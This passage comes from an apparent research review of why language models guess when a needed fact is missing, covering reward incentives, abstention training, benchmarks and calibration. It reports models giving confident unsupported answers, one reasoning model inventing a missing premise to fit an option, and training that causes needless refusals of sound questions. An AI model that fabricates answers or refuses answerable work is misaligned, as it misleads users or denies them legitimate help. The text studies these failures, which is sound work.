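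For short passages, the better explanation is that models notice the gap and answer anyway. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes detected a difference between answerable and unanswerable questions inside the models, and the models declined many of the unanswerable ones when the prompt hinted that a question might have no answer. Zhang and Li's tests of agents on single-cell files also fit this explanation, since the agents abstained far more often once they had an option to decline.

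Failing to notice the gap better explains the results for open-ended searches through long documents. Models overlooked many of the missing lines in AbsenceBench even though the prompt asked for them directly. When the medical judges were told to look for omissions, they flagged them less selectively and were no better at telling which were real. Models show both failures on problems with a missing premise, though Gu and colleagues found that failing to notice was more common.

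SciCUEval's long tables fall between a short passage and an open-ended search. They contain hundreds of similar rows, but the question specifies which one to find. Table length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o abstained far more often on the crystal table than on the molecule table. Most likely, models sometimes mistake a similar row for the right one and sometimes detect that the row is missing but supply a value anyway.

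Nobody has published the evidence needed to estimate how often models fail to notice the gap and how often they notice it and answer anyway. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B wrote out their reasoning during the test, so Yu and colleagues could count how often that reasoning includes a remark about a missing entry before the model answers. Counting the same remarks on the identification questions would show how many were false alarms.

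## Which training makes models answer regardless, and which teaches them to abstain?

A model that detects a missing row and gives a number anyway has probably learned to do so in training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further to shape how it responds (post-training). Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. If "I don't know" never earns a reward, training will tend to remove it.

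### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no points for blank answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is the earlier rule for a penalty *k* turned around, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the right penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

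A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, and an abstention always scores 0. With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess scores 0.25 points on average, so a model that guesses on 100 questions gains about 25 points over one that abstains. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, each guess averages 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points, and the guessing model loses about 200. The next table gives the average score of an answer under four penalties.

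| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

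OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show how much this kind of scoring can hide.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below zero, so a program that always abstained would outscore both.

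### Does scoring really shape training?

The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not that the tests taught models to guess. They could have done so through model selection, since developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks and prefer the ones that score well, or through reinforcement learning, where right-or-wrong marks often serve directly as the reward. Human ratings can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference.

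Kalai and colleagues reproduce one piece of evidence that post-training matters, which is that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. They don't test this directly by training models under different scoring rules. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the paper, varies the prompt rather than the training in its main experiments. These put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models with different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes released with the paper's code.

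Developers can resist the pressure to train for benchmarks that reward guessing. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that an image was missing, and gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors. OpenAI still argues that the main benchmarks have to change, because a few tests that reward abstaining have little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. Models trained to reason also differ in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The later o4-mini left almost none unanswered.

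Better search means a model needs to guess less often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails. They also argue that false answers are avoidable, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never invent an answer, although it would be of little use as a general model.

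The choice of penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, because how much harm a mistake does depends on who is asking. Kalai and colleagues accept this, so they want the threshold stated in the question. One model can then adapt and do well under every penalty, whereas with a hidden threshold, a model that abstains often does better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does better under others. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad an error is and how much doubt a reply expresses.

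Penalizing false answers has a more serious limitation when a fact is missing from a table. A model that has memorized the deleted value can give it without penalty, because the answer is true even though the table doesn't support it. To discourage such answers, a test has to mark unsupported answers wrong even when they are true, as SciCUEval does.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a reward can suppress abstention. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

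The models hadn't refused very often before this training, and it removed most of the refusals they did make. All four refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on flawed word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague. In one ordinary problem, someone writes a run of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version doesn't say that the run starts at 1. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same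 model trained on the mixture worked out that many runs would fit and replied that it didn't know.

Each cell of the next table gives the result for ordinary training first, then for training with the 10% mixture. The last column averages the published accuracies on five sets of sound maths problems.

| Model | Refused flawed competition problems (%) | Refused flawed word problems (%) | Refused unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy on sound problems (%) |
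|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The mixture greatly increased refusals in the three larger models and lowered their accuracy by two to four points. The smallest model barely changed when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the mixture, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% when they made up 30%.

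Shi and colleagues did not measure false abstention, and the small loss of accuracy doesn't show that it was rare. Refusing a sound problem lowers accuracy only if the model would have solved it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 25% of a set of olympiad problems after ordinary training and 23% after the mixed training. It could have refused any share of the remaining 77%.

A similar doubt applies to the factual questions, because none of them were answerable. A model that had learned to refuse anything that didn't look like a solvable maths problem would have scored just as well. Shi and colleagues instead see the jump from 9% to 99% as evidence that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, because its training contained only maths.

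The reward itself encourages some needless refusals, because it gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for refusing a sound problem. Let *u* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and *s* the chance that it would solve the problem if it is sound. Refusing earns *u* on average and answering earns *s*(1 − *u*), so refusing pays when

*u* > *s*/(1 + *s*).

If a model would solve a hard problem only 10% of the time, refusing earns more reward on average than answering once the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 9%. Since 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, refusing such a hard problem earns more reward even when the model detects no flaw in it.

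When half of the training problems are flawed, refusing earns more reward on average than attempting any problem the model isn't certain to solve, unless the model can tell sound problems from flawed ones. This may be why accuracy fell most with that mix, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Mislabeled training problems may also have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged only 87% of them correct, so the training probably rewarded models for refusing some problems that still had answers.

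### Judge-Then-Solve

In Judge-Then-Solve, the training method of Gu and colleagues, the model has to decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it:

1. It lists what the question provides and what it asks for.
2. It checks whether anything necessary is missing.
3. It writes a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable".
4. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it stops reasoning and explains what is missing. Otherwise it solves the problem.

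In one example, Jenny gives away a third and then a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model stops after writing that it can't combine the fractions with the two slices because the number of slices in the whole pizza is missing.

Training has two stages. The model first learns the format from 1,091 example responses written by GPT-5.2, some to sound questions and some to questions with missing information. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward for following the format, another for acting in line with the verdict, a small adjustment for length and a task reward:

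| Question | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient information | not possible | 0 | 1 |

The important difference from the reward used by Shi and colleagues is the −1 for refusing a sound question. Answering still earns *s*(1 − *u*) on average, but abstaining now earns *u* − (1 − *u*) = 2*u* − 1. Abstaining therefore pays when

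*u* > (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s*).

If the model has an 80% chance of solving the question when it is sound, the threshold is 1.8/2.8, or about 64%. The rewards for format and consistency don't affect the threshold, because a model can earn them with either verdict. The next table shows how likely missing information has to be under each reward before abstaining earns more than answering on average.

| Reward | 80% chance of solving a sound question | 10% chance |
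|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | never pays | never pays |
| Shi and colleagues | 44% | 9% |
| Gu and colleagues | 64% | 52% |

With the −1 in place, the threshold always lies between 50% and 67%, so a model gains little by refusing questions just because they are hard. But a threshold of 64% is lenient for scientific work, because it favours answering even when the model thinks the information is more likely missing than not. Developers could lower the threshold by penalising unsupported answers. If a model lost 3 points for answering an insufficient question, instead of earning 0, the threshold would fall to 31%.

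#### Results and costs

Gu and colleagues compared Judge-Then-Solve with reinforcement learning on the task reward alone, and with prompting the untrained model to check for missing information first. The *d*′ values in the next table are calculated from the two abstention rates.

| Model | Method | Abstained, insufficient (%) | Abstained, sound (%) | Published correct rate, sound (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
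| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 18.6 | 0.0 | 91.8 | undefined |
| | Prompt | 52.7 | 0.4 | 89.1 | 2.7 |
| | Task reward only | 52.7 | 0.6 | 90.3 | 2.6 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 7.6 | 86.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 21.1 | 0.0 | 97.5 | undefined |
| | Prompt | 65.8 | 1.2 | 94.0 | 2.7 |
| | Task reward only | 63.6 | 1.0 | 96.1 | 2.7 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4 | 5.3 | 93.4 | 2.2 |

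Judge-Then-Solve produced the most abstentions on insufficient questions, but also the most false abstentions. DeepSeek's sensitivity was about the same with all three methods, and Qwen3's was lower with Judge-Then-Solve. The method therefore seems to have made the models more likely to abstain, but no better at distinguishing insufficient questions from sufficient ones. These values are rough because a false abstention rate near 1% is based on few responses, and Gu and colleagues trained each version only once.

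After training, both models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they detected that something was missing. The required format makes this likely, because it leaves no room to solve a problem after an "unanswerable" verdict. Qwen3 still failed to detect the missing information in 27% of the insufficient questions, almost the same share as with the prompt alone.

The training probably hurt performance on sound questions more than the published correct rates indicate. After the first training stage alone, Qwen3 answered 76.8% of the sound questions but has a correct rate of 89.0%, which is possible only if the rate excludes the questions it refused. If every correct rate in the table excludes refusals, the share of all sound questions answered correctly fell from 91.8% to about 80% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to about 88% for Qwen3.

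Whether that is worthwhile again depends on *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer. If half the questions lack necessary information, then on this reading of the correct rates, Judge-Then-Solve beats the task reward alone for DeepSeek when *k* is more than about 0.3 times the credit for a correct answer. For Qwen3, *k* has to be slightly larger than that credit. A scientific database would probably meet both conditions.

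Teaching abstention only by example can also make models refuse questions they should answer. After the first stage alone, Qwen3 refused 23% of the sound questions and DeepSeek refused 11%. The medical version of Llama also began refusing indiscriminately after its developers mixed "I don't know" examples into its training. Reinforcement learning, which penalized needless refusals, brought both of Gu and colleagues' models back to answering more than 92% of the sound questions.

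The training problems were mainly mathematical, but the tests also included other subjects from AbstentionBench, so the overall gains suggest that some of the training carried over to those subjects. The published rates pool all the subjects, so they don't show how much the training helped in any one of them. Reinforcement learning on the task reward alone didn't reduce performance on difficult maths. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek solved 76.7% of a set of olympiad-level problems before the training and 77.8% afterwards, while Qwen3 stayed at about 87%. Gu and colleagues didn't run this check on Judge-Then-Solve.

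### Withholding the least confident answers

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and withholds every answer whose confidence score is below a threshold τ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = answers released / all questions

risk = wrong answers released / answers released

Raising the confidence threshold τ lowers coverage. A risk–coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage, which shows how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose four of ten answers are wrong, so the risk at full coverage is 40%. Withholding the two least confident answers lowers the risk to two in eight, or 25%, if both are wrong, but raises it to four in eight, or 50%, if both are right. A score unrelated to correctness would leave the risk at about 40% at every level of coverage.

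Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on two scientific datasets. In SciFact, a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In PubmedQA, it answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" from a biomedical abstract. A language model first breaks each claim or question into a few conditions that would have to hold. A smaller model then estimates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition, and fixed rules turn these estimates into an answer. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition.

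Withholding answers worked fairly well on SciFact. Whichever of six language models did the first step, the risk was about 60% at full coverage, 55% to 56% at 90% coverage and 50% to 51% at 80%, so almost all the withheld answers must have been wrong.

Every SciFact claim in the test seems to have had the same correct label, "not enough information". When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system always gave that label and scored 100%. When they forced it to choose between support and refutation, it scored 0%. Their F1 scores also match what a one-label test would produce. The test therefore measures how well the system recognises insufficient evidence. At full coverage, the system wrongly declared about 60% of the claims supported or refuted. Because the evidence never settled a claim, the test can't measure how often the method withholds an answer that the evidence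 supports.

On PubmedQA, withholding up to a fifth of the answers didn't help. The first column of figures is 100% minus the published accuracy, and the last is an estimate based on the published accuracy and the risk at 80% coverage.

| Language model | Risk at full coverage (%) | Risk at 90% (%) | Risk at 80% (%) | Share of withheld fifth that was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 65 |
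| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 67 |
| DeepSeek | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 48 |
| Mistral Large | 62.5 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 37 |

For all six models, the risk was slightly higher at 80% coverage than at full coverage, although Abdaljalil and colleagues write that withholding reduced errors substantially on both datasets. They don't report false abstention, but the last column gives a rough indication of it. The withheld answers were right a little more often than the released ones, so the system mostly chose poorly which answers to withhold. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, so the increases in risk could be due to chance. The areas under the curves suggest that risk does fall at lower coverage, but only after the system withholds many more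 answers.

The results are weak evidence about the language models themselves, because the fixed rules and the smaller model determine most of the outcome. GPT-5.2 came last on PubmedQA, behind Flan-T5, a far older and smaller model.

The confidence score suits questions whose answer is missing because it depends on the supplied evidence, not on what the language model remembers. Even a true value for gallium nitride should get a low score if no row supports it. But to work on SciCUEval's tables, the smaller model would have to distinguish mp-768851 from hundreds of similar IDs, and the one Abdaljalil and colleagues used was trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences.

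## Do low scores show a general weakness in calibrated refusal?

DeepSeek-R1 answered almost nine in ten of SciCUEval's absence questions. It may do this whenever it lacks a supported answer, or only on tests like SciCUEval. At least three explanations fit the score. The model's confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right (poor calibration). Its confidence may be informative, but the model may answer almost regardless of it (a general answering bias). Or it may abstain sensibly elsewhere but fail here because the tables are long and the prompt never mentions declining (a task-specific weakness). Other evidence can help distinguish these explanations.

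| Explanation | Abstention on other tests | Confidence | Effect of an invitation to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration | Too little or too much | Doesn't match how often the model is right | More abstentions, often on the wrong questions |
| General answering bias | Too little almost everywhere | Lower when the model is wrong, but the model ignores it | Small |
| Weakness tied to the task | Reasonable on shorter or clearer material | Reasonable on other material | Large |

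### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta released in June 2025, tests 20 models on 20 datasets. The researchers kept 17 of the 82 existing datasets they had shortlisted, and made three more by deleting the background from mathematics and science questions. A judge model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

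The next table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, which SciCUEval also tested, abstained when it should have on each of the six kinds of question.

| Kind | Example | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79 |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53 |
| Out-of-date knowledge | A television series' current audience score | 95 |
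| Subjective | Who the most innovative living inventor is | 73 |
| Missing context | What a university holds every February, with a passage that mentions no February event | 69 |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82 |

Questions with missing context are the closest to SciCUEval's absence questions, on which the same model abstained only 5.88% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B show a similar gap, averaging 69% and 64% across the Meta benchmark's datasets but 19.51% and 6.87% on SciCUEval. Part of the gap comes from grading, since the Meta benchmark's judge also counted sufficiently hedged answers as abstentions. But both models abstained on about two-thirds of the Meta benchmark's unanswerable questions, so they don't answer everything by habit.

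Scores also vary widely among the questions with missing context. Inspect Evals, an open library of model tests from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, includes a smaller re-run of *AbstentionBench* with Llama 3.1 8B. The model abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems that lacked their background information, but on 37% of questions in MediQ, a medical dataset with incomplete patient details. It abstained 71% to 83% of the time on three datasets whose supplied text lacked the answer, including SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, the older reading tests that use general-interest paragraphs and research papers, respectively.

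Question format may explain some of this variation. The re-run's published scores average 53% for the seven multiple-choice datasets and 72% for the fourteen open-ended ones. This is only weak evidence because the two groups also differ in subject, but it is consistent with the very low rates on SciCUEval's multiple-choice text questions.

Abstention scores seem to depend more on the questions in a test than on the model tested. Most of the ordinary instruction-tuned models averaged between 63% and 71%, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores on individual datasets in the re-run differed by up to 54 points. No model came first on every dataset. OpenAI's o1, for example, beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not overall. There appears to be no published analysis of whether models that abstain well on one kind of question also do so on others.

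Larger models were no better at abstaining. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions where they should have, although the two larger versions answered more of the ordinary questions correctly.

How often the models abstained needlessly is less clear. The Meta researchers found that precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. The re-run's overall precision was only 54.2%. If half of its questions were unanswerable, Llama must have abstained on about 56% of the answerable ones and 66% of the unanswerable ones, a *d*′ of 0.3. If 30% were unanswerable, the false abstention rate would be about 24% and *d*′ about 1.1. Some of the good scores may therefore reflect a readiness to hedge rather than an ability to tell which questions lack an answer.

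### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

The Meta researchers' most quoted result is that abstention falls by 24% on average after reasoning training. It comes from comparing two instruction-tuned models with versions of them trained further to write out their reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Abstained when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
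| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |

The 24% figure is the average of two drops, 20 and 28 percentage points. As a share of the original rates, the average drop is about 35%.

One of s1.1's failures shows how this can happen. The question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but it gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot. s1.1 correctly wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing. Instead of giving that as its answer, it tried several lengths to find one that would produce one of the four options, then chose option B.

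Two pairs are not enough to show that reasoning training always has this effect. The same researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of models released at successive stages of training, and found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered abstention by only one or two points on average. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

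*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning and instruction-tuned models from six families and concludes that the reasoning models abstain worse. Its main statistical result is that the gap between how well models answer and how well they abstain is wider in the reasoning models. But that gap would also widen if reasoning training improved answers without changing abstention.

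Results from tests that supply documents suggest the opposite. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built at China Mobile from real queries to company search systems. In 227 of its 983 cases, the retrieved documents are on the right topic but don't contain enough evidence to answer. The 13 models declined to answer between 6.6% (Qwen3-30B-Instruct) and 42.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) of these cases. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a refusal rate 18.1 percentage points higher than the instruction-tuned version.

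On SciCUEval, too, DeepSeek-R1 abstained about twice as often as DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning may help a model check documents when it has them, but lead it to invent the missing condition when it has only a puzzle. Even with documents, longer reasoning doesn't always help much. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, its refusal accuracy improved by less than one point.

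Miao and colleagues also provide the best evidence against blaming the prompt for low scores. Only some of their cases included explicit rules for handling evidence. With the rules, all 13 models recognised contradictions between documents significantly more often, but only two changed significantly in how often they declined when evidence was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 declined slightly less often with the rules.

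This comparison has weaknesses. The rules also covered matters such as citation, so some of them may not have told the model to decline. The researchers didn't assign the rules at random. Only 69 of the missing-evidence cases lacked them, which is too few to detect a moderate effect. Each prompt also set several other requirements, such as a persona and an output format, and no model met all of them in more than 26.8% of the cases with noisy documents. A model may overlook a rule about missing evidence in a long list even if it would follow that rule when given no others.

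### GPT-4o on several tests

GPT-4o's rate of failing to abstain varies widely between tests. It failed to abstain on about 80% of SciCUEval's absence questions, but on only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused in RefusalBench, the test by Muhamed and colleagues.

| Test | Material supplied | How the prompt treats declining | Abstained when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
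| SciCUEval, text | Five scientific papers | Printed prompt asks for option labels only | 0.3 |
| SciCUEval, all | Papers, or 200 to 300 entries | Printed prompt doesn't mention it | 19.5 |
| Altered medical exam questions | None | Lists "None of the other answers" | 49 |
| *AbstentionBench* | Sometimes a passage | Usually doesn't mention it | 69 |
| RefusalBench | One passage | Gives a code for each reason to refuse | 95.7 |

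A fixed tendency to answer can't explain both 0.3% and 95.7%, but differences in the prompts and in the length of the material could. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4o still refused 92.6% of all questions when RefusalBench supplied ten passages, though ten passages are much easier to check than 300 rows.

In signal detection terms, GPT-4o may have distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well on both tests, but it leaned towards answering on SciCUEval and towards refusing on RefusalBench. Its *d*′, which measures how well it distinguished them, was at least 0.4 on SciCUEval, and about 1.5 if it wrongly abstained on 1% of the identification questions. On RefusalBench, *d*′ was about 1.4. Its criterion *c*, which is positive when a model leans towards answering, was between 1.1 and 1.6 on SciCUEval for false abstention rates from 1% to the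 highest possible. On RefusalBench, *c* was about −1.0, because the model also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered.

Criteria from different tests are not strictly comparable, but a change from answering far too often to refusing far too often is too large to dismiss. If GPT-4o has a stable trait, it is more likely to be sensitivity than readiness to answer.

The format of a question can also cause needless abstentions, which *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) calls "abstention inflation". When researchers prompted models to explain their abstentions, the explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question was objectively unanswerable, not that the model couldn't solve it. A model's explanation for abstaining is therefore poor evidence that it detected a missing fact.

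### Questions answered from memory

If models answered too readily in general, they should also do so when they have no documents and must rely on their training. The company Artificial Analysis tests this with a benchmark that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced to measure factual recall and "knowledge calibration". Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

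Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

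Fable scores higher than Carbon if *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is less than about half the credit for a correct one. Otherwise, Carbon scores higher. A scientist filling a database would want Carbon's behaviour.

Fable abstained or answered partially on only about 10% of the Artificial Analysis questions. It abstained on 36.1% of Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic questions, even though the correct answer was among the options. The tests differ in setting and difficulty, but Fable is another model that leans towards answering on one test and towards declining on another.

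The lowest rates also show that current models can avoid most wrong answers when answering from memory. On the benchmark's first version, two Google models had hallucination rates of 88% and 85%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 58% and GPT-5.1 had 51%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The two versions use different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the questions alone are unlikely to explain a drop from more than 80% to 11% or less among Google's models. The drop suggests that how readily a model guesses depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

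A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, however. A program that never answered would score 0%, and on an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate also doesn't measure how many of a model's abstentions were needless, because that depends on which of the unanswered questions the model would have got right.

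These scores are little help in predicting whether a model will abstain when a fact is missing from a document. A model that declines when it can't recall a protein's function may still take the function from the wrong row of a table and state it confidently, because the answer seems to have a source. None of the Gemini 4 models has a published SciCUEval score, which would show whether it also declines when working from supplied material.

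### Why a rejection rate can't measure calibration

Suppose that a model estimates the probability *p* that it has a supported answer, and abstains when *p* is below a threshold τ. Its rejection rate is then

P(*p* < τ | the fact is absent).

The rejection rate depends on two unknowns, how sure the model is of its answers and how sure it must be before it answers. A rate of zero can come from a model that is 95% sure of every unsupported answer, or from one that is only 5% sure but answers whenever it is more than 1% sure.

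Even a perfectly calibrated model may never abstain, as in the example of the chemist's hundred deleted rows. On SciCUEval, the fact is present in about two-thirds of the identification and absence questions combined. A model that always estimated a two-thirds chance that the fact was present, without reading the table, would be almost perfectly calibrated because its estimates would match the overall frequency. But if it answered whenever its estimate was above 50%, it would answer every question, including those where the fact is missing.

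The hallucination rate has the same limitation. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model is right to answer every question, because it earns 60 points and would earn none by abstaining. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered all 20 of the questions it didn't get right instead of abstaining.

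*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three steps: finding a score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, calibrating that score, and choosing the threshold for giving an answer. A failure at any of these steps could cause a low rejection rate.

Researchers can separate these failures by asking a model for its confidence or by changing the penalty. If a model used the best threshold for a penalty of *k* points, *k*/(1 + *k*), its rejection rates at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points would show how often its confidence was below 50%, 75% and 90%. Comparing these rates with how often its answers were supported would measure calibration. This works only if the model adjusts its threshold to the penalty, and several experiments suggest that many models don't.

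### Confidence and abstention in the same models

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 models on 1,273 medical exam questions under five levels of penalty for wrong answers. No model declined a question at any level. In one version of the instructions, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 25. Under those rules, answering every question gives a score above zero only if fewer than 1 in 26 answers (about 4%) are wrong. The models got 6% to 36% wrong, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

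On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, several models did abstain more often as the penalty rose. GPT-4o's abstention rate reached 20.76% at a penalty of 100 points, where a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The penalties therefore had some effect when the questions were hard enough.

These results alone don't show whether the models ignored the penalty or were wrongly certain of their answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports an experiment that also asked models for their confidence. As penalties rose, the models kept answering, and their stated confidence barely changed. They would have scored considerably higher if they had answered only when their stated confidence was above the best threshold. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

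This is good evidence for an answering bias, because the models' confidence contained useful information that a simple rule could have used better than the models did.

Other work shows that confidence does influence the decision to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence as they answered questions, then let them abstain. Two measures of confidence together predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.72. Given one question a model declined and one it answered, the measures would identify the declined one 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal activations predicted abstention better than the two measures could alone, although a probe trained on those activations to predict whether the answer was correct reached only 0.59. Models' decisions to decline therefore seem to depend on something besides their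 chance of being right.

The two studies are compatible. Confidence may help determine which questions a model declines, while the penalty for a mistake has too little effect on how many it declines. In signal detection terms, the model has some sensitivity, but its criterion stays where training and the prompt set it.

The models' confidence is also far from accurate. Muhamed and colleagues asked models for a confidence level with each reply and calculated the expected calibration error,

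ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of replies at confidence level *b* and *N* is the total. An error of 0 is perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, with 0.286, and GPT-4.1 did worst, with 0.546. Between 73% and 99% of each model's replies were at the highest level, which stood for about 95% confidence, but only 68.5% of Claude's replies at that level were correct and 40.6% of GPT-4.1's.

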